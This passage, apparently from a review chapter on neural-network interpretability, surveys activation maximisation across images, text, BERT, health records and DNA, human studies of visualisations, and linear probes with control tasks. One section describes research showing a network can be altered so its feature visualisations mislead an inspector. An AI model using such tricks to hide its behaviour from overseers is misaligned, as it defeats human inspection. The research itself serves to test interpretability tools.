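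Without the penalty, the result is usually coloured noise. To see why, suppose a neuron multiplies each of 120,000 pixel values by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the activation typically differs from its average by only about 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the activation by 12, and a person would hardly see the difference. Together, such tiny changes affect the activation more than anything recognisable does. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way that a classifier labels "bell pepper", although nobody would see a pepper in it.

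Many penalties therefore make the image smoother, for example by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some methods blur the image slightly after each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that still activate the feature after small movements can build up. These methods improve the texture more than the overall layout. An image for "bell pepper" may show scattered pieces of shiny green skin instead of one pepper. This could mean that the network learned only the pieces, or that adding another piece is the easiest way to raise the activation.

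The results look more natural when the search uses a generative model, a separate network G that turns a short code h into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code, which has 4,096 numbers in one well-known version, to maximise a(G(h)) − R(h). It can only reach images that G can produce, so a realistic pepper may show only that G draws peppers well. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator.

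Other methods try to get natural images without a generator. MACO describes an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at its typical value in photographs, and adjusts only how the waves line up. VITAL builds an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real reference photographs, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. This discourages repetition, such as many ears on one dog, because photographs rarely contain it. VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron, which helps to remove grass from the image for a neuron that detects animal ears. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. For neurons inside the network, however, the references are the image patches that already activate the neuron most, so the constructed image is closer to a summary of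 those patches and less likely to reveal something the data lacks.

### What people learn from the images

An attractive image may not be informative, so researchers have tested whether people who see preferred inputs can predict a neuron's behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained with labels. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

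The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with constructed images and 92% with photographs from the dataset. They were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. The test may favour photographs because the two new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable for this use, but it doesn't settle whether constructed images help with unusual inputs.

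Supporters also argued that constructed images isolate what causes an activation. Photographs of dog eyes nearly always include the dog's face, whereas a constructed image could contain only the eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies with the square in different places and chose the copy they thought still activated the neuron more. Constructed images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Participants were right 68% of the time after seeing constructed images and 66 to 67% after seeing photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture. Those who saw no examples still scored 60%, presumably because they could often guess which part of a picture mattered.

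Larger networks did not make the task easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons in nine networks, seven trained on labels and two on captions. With photographs, people scored around 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than the oldest and smallest. They scored lower with constructed images for all nine.

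More worryingly, performance depended heavily on how extreme the test photographs were. In the original test, people chose between two photographs from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, taking the stronger one from the 99th percentile, so that it still activated the neuron more than about 99 out of 100 others did. Performance fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were constructed images. People can apparently learn from preferred inputs to recognise other extreme inputs without learning much about the rest of the range.

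### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has improved both the images and the tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covered-photograph task with 174 people to evaluate MACO. Both the visualisation method and the network affected how often participants chose correctly. But all the neurons came from the output layer, where each one corresponds to a labelled class. An image for "candle" may be easier to interpret than one for an unnamed feature in a middle layer.

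Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which should have reduced participants to guessing, or 50% accuracy. Participants still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. Participants could use the weakest examples to rule out the wrong answer without understanding what the neuron responded to. The flaw also affected the ranking of networks, since the one with the higher raw score in the 2023 study falls behind when both are measured from these baselines.

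Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks. In one, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The features were dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders. Participants saw a constructed image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a location score of 50 corresponds to chance.

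| Network | Training | Location score | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | no labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 71 | 3.68 |

People were worse at locating features in both networks trained without labels than in ViT-B, the network of similar size trained with labels. They also agreed less when describing those features. People were worst at locating DINOv2's features but most confident about them, so relying on a viewer's feeling of having understood a feature is unwise.

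The comparison may be somewhat unfair to unlabelled training, because the experimenters selected features that mattered for sorting images into labelled categories. The gap also isn't inevitable, since DINOv3, whose training encourages features tied to particular places in the image, did much better than DINOv2. Every participant saw constructed and natural images together, so we can't tell from this study which kind helped.

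### How a visualisation can mislead

The human experiments test whether people can interpret a preferred input. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examine whether the constructed image reflects the network's normal behaviour. They altered InceptionV1 so that a neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produced an image of a doughnut for that neuron.

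The alteration relies on the fact that constructed images look different from photographs at every stage, starting from the initial noise. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed image. If D is the activation of a doughnut neuron, F that of a feather neuron and k a very large constant, one can write the new neuron's activation as

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\left(F-k(1-E)\right)$$

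For a photograph, E = 1, which makes the doughnut term negative, so A = F. For a constructed image, E = 0, so A = D. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the neurons' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. In another network, a different method gave all 512 neurons in one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy.

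A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from an inspector, but few people would expect to find it in an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If a constructed image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. But in the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for constructed images were about as different from those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of different classes were from one another. The similarity rose only in the last third.

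They also proved that knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values is generally not enough to predict its other values. For example, x¹⁰⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰ both increase from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so they have the same preferred input, x = 1. Yet at x = 0.5 the first is almost 0 and the second is almost 1.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that trained networks usually behave like its example, and Borowski's participants did learn something from constructed images. The example applies equally to the dataset inputs that produce the strongest responses, since they also come only from the top of the range. This may help explain why people did so badly once the photographs became slightly less extreme.

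### Why text needs a different method

Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. One can compute the gradient of the feature's response with respect to those numbers and take a step, but the new list will almost certainly not be the embedding of any token.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that finishing the search and then picking the word with the nearest embedding works badly. The embeddings they constructed had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The words chosen this way activated neurons less than phrases found by searching a collection of text.

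There are three main ways around the problem. The first starts with a weighted mix of words and gradually narrows it to definite ones. The second allows inputs that don't correspond to words and studies them directly. The third uses the gradient only to pick candidate tokens, then tests those tokens in the network.

### Relaxed word choices

Poerner and colleagues gave every word in the vocabulary a share q_v at each position in a phrase, with the shares adding up to 1. The network receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these shares. Shares can change smoothly, so gradient steps work again. But the best input may then be a blend of many words, which is no easier to read than an arbitrary embedding. To force a choice, they used a method called the Gumbel softmax, which replaces each share by

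$$p_v=\frac{\exp\left((\log q_v+g_v)/\tau\right)}{\sum_u\exp\left((\log q_u+g_u)/\tau\right)}$$

Here g_v is random noise, which lets the search try different words, and τ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Suppose two words have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the noise, they keep these shares at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the stronger word has about 98%. By the end of the search, one word has nearly the whole share at each position.

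The method was tested on a network trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene. In both halves, the method produced higher activations than searching the captions did.

Constructing phrases could also reveal meanings that searching the captions missed. For a neuron that helps predict the word "race", the strongest phrase in the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The constructed phrase "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" reached 13.32 and showed that the neuron also responds to motorbikes. Constructed phrases for the visual half rarely contained words such as "a" or "under", which suggests that this half largely ignores them. The search didn't show this because real captions are full of such words.

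Poerner and colleagues judged phrases by how strongly they activated a neuron, and did not test whether the phrases helped readers understand the neuron better. "Fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" activates a food neuron more than "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" does, but a reader can learn nearly as much about the neuron from the second phrase with less effort.

### Inputs that are not words

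In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the preferred input be a word. They studied BERT, a language model trained mainly to fill in hidden words. For each of 924 neurons, they constructed the embedding that activated it most, without penalizing unnatural inputs, and compared this embedding with those of real words.

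The constructed inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The real word that activated each neuron most produced an average of 1.28, about 3% of that. The constructed inputs were also far from any word, with an average similarity of 0.124 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the constructed input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

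Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that explaining them by the words that activate them most is unfaithful. They acknowledge that a search without a penalty may instead find the equivalent of the noise that a classifier labels "bell pepper", an explanation that seems at least as likely. These embeddings never occur when BERT is in use, so the other 97% of the activation may have little to do with how it processes language. The experiment also used one word at a time, so it would have missed neurons that respond to phrases. The "neurons" were outputs of BERT's MLP blocks, not the separate neurons inside them.

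The method did recover words from groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the team chose the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum activation, and constructed an input for the whole group. The word nearest to that input was the original word in 67% of cases with groups of 250 neurons, but never with groups of 10. The team accepts that choosing neurons by a word and then recovering that word is somewhat circular, but the failure with 10 neurons shows that success was not guaranteed.

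### Searching over real tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, keep to real tokens throughout. "Dreaming" is an informal name for activation maximisation. For a text of n tokens, they maximise

$$f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

where f(t) is the feature's activation and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The sum is large for gibberish, so it plays the part of R(x) for images. For text, a language model can supply this measure of naturalness, whereas for a table or a patient's record it is less obvious what could.

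The procedure keeps eight texts of 12 tokens, each for a different value of λ. In every round, it uses the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacement tokens at each position. It makes 32 variants of every text, each with one token replaced by one from the list, and runs the network on all of them. Then it keeps the best text for each λ. After 300 rounds, the texts range from fairly natural to gibberish with very high activations.

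Thompson and colleagues applied this search to Pythia-12B, a model trained to predict the next token. One neuron in an MLP block responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie for example", which are rare in ordinary text but activated the neuron more than either phrase alone. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Among texts of ordinary fluency, the constructed ones reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest found in 500 million tokens of data.

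In a test on random directions in the residual stream, however, searching 100 million tokens did slightly better than construction when the constructed texts had to be reasonably fluent. The results of construction also varied a great deal with the starting point. Over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the method only once might miss what the neuron mainly responds to.

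Even a successful search reveals only part of a neuron's behaviour. Above an activation of 5, the "example" neuron responded almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated texts activated it at levels up to 5. For another neuron, the constructed texts mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron did. They compared activations and fluency but ran no test with readers, so it is unclear whether their texts explain a neuron better than real sentences do. The same question arises for texts that AI agents write to activate a neuron.

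### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Real sentences are easy to understand, but those from a single source may share a pattern so clear that a reader names the feature with confidence, even though another source would suggest a different name. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences all asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

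To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a feature's strongest examples or random sentences. The sentences came from four sources containing 624,712 in all. Both people found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the sources, and random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets. A clear theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a network uses that particular neuron to represent the theme.

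A direction in BERT's activation space can seem to represent different things in different text sources because similar sentences have similar activations and so form clusters. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one source has sentences about songs near the point (3, 1) and recipes near (1, 3). The sentences that activate the first neuron most are all about songs, and those that activate the second most are all recipes. Nearly any direction between the two also picks out one cluster or the other. If another source has battles near (3, 1) and football near (1, 3), the same directions will seem to represent battles or football. In BERT, sentences from the four sources do occupy largely separate regions.

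A few unusual sentences contribute to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of the strongest examples, although the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed those sentences. Some of the people looking for patterns also saw them more readily than others.

The neurons in this study were coordinates of the final vector that BERT computes for a whole sentence. Like coordinates of the residual stream, they are not necessarily more meaningful than random directions. Neurons inside an MLP block might do better in the same test, but finding out would require testing them against random directions too.

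Some meanings held across all four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by each neuron's activation into five groups, from weakest to strongest, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single source, the token's count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs. The same was true in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. This check uses the whole range of activations, so it can reveal a consistent trend that the ten strongest sentences would hide.

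## Why a picture can explain a feature and a patient record usually cannot

Researchers who show a reader a preferred input and consider the feature explained are relying on an argument that they seldom spell out. *Learning Realistic Patterns from Unrealistic Stimuli* (2020) quotes an early version from the 2009 work that introduced activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues wrote there that the pattern to which a unit responds most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". For a person to learn anything from such a pattern, three premises have to hold:

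1. A researcher can display the preferred input in the form of the data, for example as a photograph if the network processes photographs.
2. A viewer recognises what the display shows.
3. What the viewer recognises is what the feature responds to.

Photographs are easy to display and recognise because a screen can show any grid of pixel values and people have practised recognising objects all their lives. It is less certain that what they recognise is what the feature responds to, since people who had studied a neuron's preferred inputs did much worse when the test photographs were slightly less extreme. With other kinds of data, display and recognition can fail too, and viewers who recognise nothing have no testable guess about the feature.

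| Data | What a screen can show | Who can recognise it | What the feature may respond to instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | The image | Almost anyone | Something else in the picture |
| Text | Words, if the search keeps to real tokens | Anyone who knows the language | A theme peculiar to one collection of text |
| Tables | Numbers with column names | People who know the columns and their usual values | Combinations of values that never occur |
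| Coded health records | Codes and dates | Clinicians and medical coders | Hospital routine |
| Physiological signals | Wavy lines | Specialists, often after further processing | Disturbances such as eye movements |
| Protein and DNA sequences | A string of letters | Hardly anyone by sight | Which species biologists happened to sample |

### Text and brain recordings

Text comes closest to photographs, because a preferred input made of real tokens still consists of words or pieces of words. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how readable such inputs are by constructing short prompts for dictionary entries in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Three raters, one of them an author, scored the prompts for 60 entries from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples).

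Their simplest search method usually produced gibberish that mixed languages, scripts and fragments of words. Even so, when a prompt activated an entry more than any text in the reference collection did, the raters could nearly always see the pattern. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made no clear difference to the scores. But the raters had already seen a written explanation of each entry and real text that activated it. So the test shows that people can find a known pattern in gibberish, which is easier than working out an unknown one.

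Text also makes the match easy to check. If a reader thinks that a feature responds to the word "refund", a researcher can delete the word and see whether the activation falls. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) compares this kind of removal across data types, as a way to explain classifiers' predictions. Researchers can't delete part of an image, so they cover it instead, and the result depends on what they cover it with. In one example, a classifier gave a photograph an 84% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. The probability fell to 15% when Sokol and Flach painted all but one of the photograph's 11 regions black, but only to 78% when they painted each region in its own average colour.

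Tables are harder still, because most models for tables need a value in every column. If we replace a patient's potassium level with the average, the record describes a patient with normal potassium rather than one whose potassium is unknown.

Physiological signals are hard to recognise, even though they are easy to display. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (Truong, Makeig and Delorme, 2021) examines a network trained with labels to tell male from female participants by their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Each input was a two-second recording from 24 electrodes. Some of the recordings that most activated the output neurons were physiologically implausible. One showed strong drifts that probably came from eye movements.

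Truong and colleagues also constructed preferred inputs, and interpreted them by measuring the strength of each frequency. Twenty inputs constructed for the "male" output had a peak at 7 to 8 hertz that the "female" ones lacked. Real recordings from the two groups differed in roughly the same range, which supports this interpretation. But someone who recognises the peak has recognised only a summary of the input. An average over all electrodes, for example, would miss activity that moves from the front of the head to the back, so they also made animated maps of the scalp.

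### A worked patient record

Suppose a network trained on hospital records has a feature with the activation

$$a=0.8c+0.6p$$

where c is the patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and p is the patient's potassium. Both are standardised, so 0 means the average patient and 1 means one standard deviation above average.

This activation has no upper limit, so activation maximisation must restrict the input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a penalty on the input's squared length, which for images produces mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour. A similar restriction here allows only inputs of length 5, so c² + p² = 25. The maximum is then at c = 4 and p = 3, where the activation is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

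The display consists of the numbers 4 and 3, which are just the feature's weights multiplied by five, so a reader who already knew the weights learns nothing new. The numbers also don't describe a recognisable patient with an age, a history and a reason for being in hospital. The restriction on length has no medical basis. Under it, a creatinine of 4 with a potassium of −3 is as plausible as the constructed record, although failing kidneys tend to raise both.

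Converting the numbers back to ordinary units makes the record easier to interpret. If average creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL and average potassium is 4.2 mmol/L, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the record shows a creatinine of 3.0 and a potassium of 5.7. A doctor would probably think of kidney failure. After working with professionals in five fields, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) recommend this conversion in *The Need for Interpretable Features* and describe standardised values as almost never interpretable.

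Now suppose there is a third input, m, which is 1 if nobody measured the patient's potassium and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 0.5, and that the restriction on length still covers only the two blood values. An optimiser that treats the inputs as independent will keep c = 4 and p = 3 and set m = 1, because this raises the activation from 5 to 5.5. The result is a record with a very high potassium value that nobody measured, which is impossible.

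A rule can prevent this. If the hospital's software fills in missing values with the average, the optimiser should set p = 0 whenever m = 1. The best record without a potassium test then has c = 5 and an activation of 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 = 4.5. The earlier record with c = 4 and p = 3 has an activation of 5, so the optimiser returns that record instead.

If the weight of m were greater than 1, however, the record without a potassium test would activate the feature most. That record could occur in real data, and it correctly shows that the feature responds to a missing test. But a reader couldn't tell from it whether the doctors saw no need for the test, the patient left early or another hospital had already done it.

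Real records contain too many such dependencies for anyone to write a rule for each. Deep Patient, for instance, had tens of thousands of inputs. The alternative, as with images, is to restrict the search with a separate model of realistic data. According to *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017), if this model is too loose, the constructed input may be far from any real case. If it follows the data too closely, the search mostly returns typical cases and may miss the unusual inputs on which the network fails.

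### Obstacles in health data

Pixels share a unit of measurement and have meaningful neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would lose no information, but nobody could recognise anything in the result. The columns of a table have no natural order, and their units differ. In a photograph of a bird, a part could be a wing, but *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) points out that without spatial structure it is hard even to identify meaningful "parts" of a medical record.

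Turning the table into a picture does not solve this. Several methods assign each column to a pixel so that image networks can process tables. Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues (2026) observe in *VG-TIE* that viewers need a separate key to find out which pixel stands for which column. In their version, each column has a dot that is green for above-average values, red for below-average values and black for the average. Viewers can see immediately that a value is unusually high, but they still need a key to learn that it is, for example, glucose.

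People also tend to think about quantities in categories. Sokol and Flach contrast "high sugar content" with "70g of sugar per 100g of a product". Converting the number to a category requires choosing a threshold, and a different threshold can change the explanation.

Codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures raise the same difficulty as words, because one diagnosis can't be changed into another in small steps. The search methods developed for text could be adapted to codes, and a reader could look up each code in a codebook. But a list of codes has no grammar to show how they are related. If it contains diabetes, a foot ulcer and an antibiotic, the reader has to guess whether the antibiotic was for the ulcer.

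Billing codes also don't always reflect a patient's true or current condition, as Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*. They used a linear method, not a deep network, to extract 2,000 patterns from 9,195 variables without labels. Each pattern came with only a serial number, and the team used clinical expertise to name the ones it needed to report.

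The irregular timing of medical tests affects what a display can show. In *Computational Phenotype Discovery Using Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Lasko, Denny and Levy (2013) studied uric acid blood tests from 4,368 people with gout or acute leukaemia. The gaps between tests ranged from hours to years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's results and trained an autoencoder on 30-day pieces of these curves, without using the diagnoses.

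The team could draw the first-layer features directly, as slopes, peaks and steps. They could not do this for the second layer, so for each feature they overlaid the 100 pieces of curve that activated it most. Anyone can recognise a rising line in such a plot, but the line comes partly from the fitting method, which had to fill in the days between tests. A reader also can't tell from the shape why the level rose. When the team grouped patients by these features, they found subgroups within each disease and suspected that these mostly reflected differences in treatment.

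Values are often missing for a reason. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order a test because they suspect a problem, so a missing test may mean that nobody was worried. If software fills the gap with an estimate, viewers may mistake the estimate for a measurement. Zytek and colleagues saw this confusion among specialists who monitor satellites, when a display did not distinguish estimated values from real ones.

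Even the amount of data depends on how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared patients across the classes of a scale that anaesthetists use to rate health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1).

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, ordering the test was itself associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

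An expert can misname a feature even when the records that most activate it are easy to recognise. Those records might show both severe infections and blood tests ordered at three in the morning. A clinician might notice the infections and name the feature "sepsis" when it actually responds to the blood tests ordered at that hour.

Researchers have made a similar mistake without a neural network. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients, which researchers at first attributed to the body clock. It later turned out that the rhythm arose at least partly because sicker patients were tested more often.

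Experiments on recognition also need people who can read the data, and few people can read health records. Colin and colleagues recruited hundreds of people for their study of image networks. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians, who had an average of 17.5 years of experience, on models that predict complications after heart surgery. The clinicians found some summary values, such as an average heart rate, less interpretable than the original signal, though this observation came from building a tool rather than from a controlled experiment. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that had measured the interpretability of features with users.

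### Pictures or vocabulary

One could object that whether people can interpret data depends on their vocabulary, not on whether the data are images. Most people can't interpret chest scans or slides of stained tissue, even though these are images, but anyone who knows the language can read a text. Zytek and colleagues similarly define a readable input as one that uses a vocabulary its users already know.

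Medical images support the objection. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv3's activations for 909,873 CT and MRI images. DINOv3 is a network trained without labels. The images that activate each dictionary entry are easy to display, but a viewer needs training to see what they have in common. Another AI model described 100 of the entries using the images and information such as the body region, and a separate run of that model checked the descriptions. Wesp and colleagues leave evaluation by experts to later work.

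Interpreting text can require special knowledge too. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt that activated two dictionary entries at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, the result included the words "Stark magnet". The phrase makes sense only to readers who know that Tony Stark is a character in those films.

But understanding the vocabulary isn't enough. Zytek and colleagues also worked with child welfare staff, who used a model that estimates the risk to a child. One expert understood the words but could not see why missing dates of birth for both parents would lower the estimated risk.

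Images also have an advantage that vocabulary does not explain, which is that people easily see that several images are alike, even without knowing what they show. Someone without medical training who sees nine tissue slides full of dark purple dots could probably pick out a tenth. This could be enough to pass the test in which participants choose the photograph that activates a neuron more, even if they had no idea what the dots were. Experiments with laypeople and medical images could check this prediction. With nine patient records of thousands of numbers each, even a specialist would have to calculate what they have in common.

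Much of the vocabulary for biological sequences does not exist yet. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) compares learning biology from such data to deciphering an extinct language. Researchers have to infer the vocabulary, the grammar is largely unknown, and no living speaker can confirm what they infer. Proteins at least have a fixed alphabet of 20 amino acids. DNA has no spaces or punctuation, so a model's developers have to decide where one "word" ends and the next begins. Some short stretches of DNA help control when a gene is active, but their effect depends on their number, spacing, direction and order. Goodfire similarly describes the output of text models as human-readable and the inputs of DNA models as less so.

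If activation maximisation produces a nonsensical image, a viewer can usually see that something has gone wrong. But almost nobody can tell a meaningful DNA sequence from a nonsensical one by looking at it, so the search could succeed completely without anyone noticing.

The comparison with an extinct language fits patient records less well, because doctors know the language of those records. They and their colleagues wrote them for treatment and billing, though, and not to explain disease. The comparison also leaves out that biologists can make a new sequence in the laboratory and measure what it does, while people who decipher ancient texts can't question the writers. Cai and colleagues mention working enzymes that a language model designed. A preferred input that nobody can read may therefore still suggest a useful experiment to biologists.

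## Probes and concept vectors: testing for a concept chosen in advance

When preferred inputs are hard to interpret, researchers can instead choose a named concept, such as "noun" or "infection", and test whether a network's activations reflect it. This removes the need to recognise a feature by eye but requires examples labelled with the concept.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small model, trained with labels, that predicts a known quantity from a network's activations. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network on labelled inputs and record the activations at one layer. They train a classifier to predict the labels from these activations, then measure its accuracy on inputs not used in training. The labels affect only the probe, so the method also works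 for networks trained without labels. Radford and colleagues' sentiment classifier was a probe in this sense.

A linear probe gives each of K possible labels a probability:

$$p(y=k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(a_k\cdot h+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(a_j\cdot h+b_j)}$$

Here h is the list of activations, a_k is the list of weights for label k, and b_k is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With two labels, the result depends only on the activation along one direction, a₁ − a₂, and a threshold. For a numerical quantity, such as blood pressure, the probe predicts w·h + b. Researchers usually score this prediction by R², the share of the quantity's variation that the prediction accounts for.

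### When the probe does the work

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises the word "walk" and remembers that it is a verb. This probe would label "walk" correctly even if the network represented nothing about grammar.

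Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise words and memorise their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model trained without labels.

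| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger neural network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the network used nearly all its extra flexibility to memorise. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

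Later papers question what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. Pure memorising is therefore the best strategy for the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. This shows that control accuracy depends on how easily the activations reveal each word, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

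Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. They are most useful when the shortcut a probe could take would also work on the random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model's internal state would lead to success. Success rates varied with the state's position, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

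In hospital data, the shortcut could be the patient's identity. If hours from one patient's stay appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can identify the patient and output the diagnosis it was trained on. Retraining the probe with a randomly chosen diagnosis label for each patient would show how well it can do this.

### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much work a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe and it assigns the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

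In the version that is easier to use, called the online code, Alice sends a first batch of labels without any help. Both then train a probe on this batch and use it to encode the next one, retraining on everything sent so far after each batch. The total is

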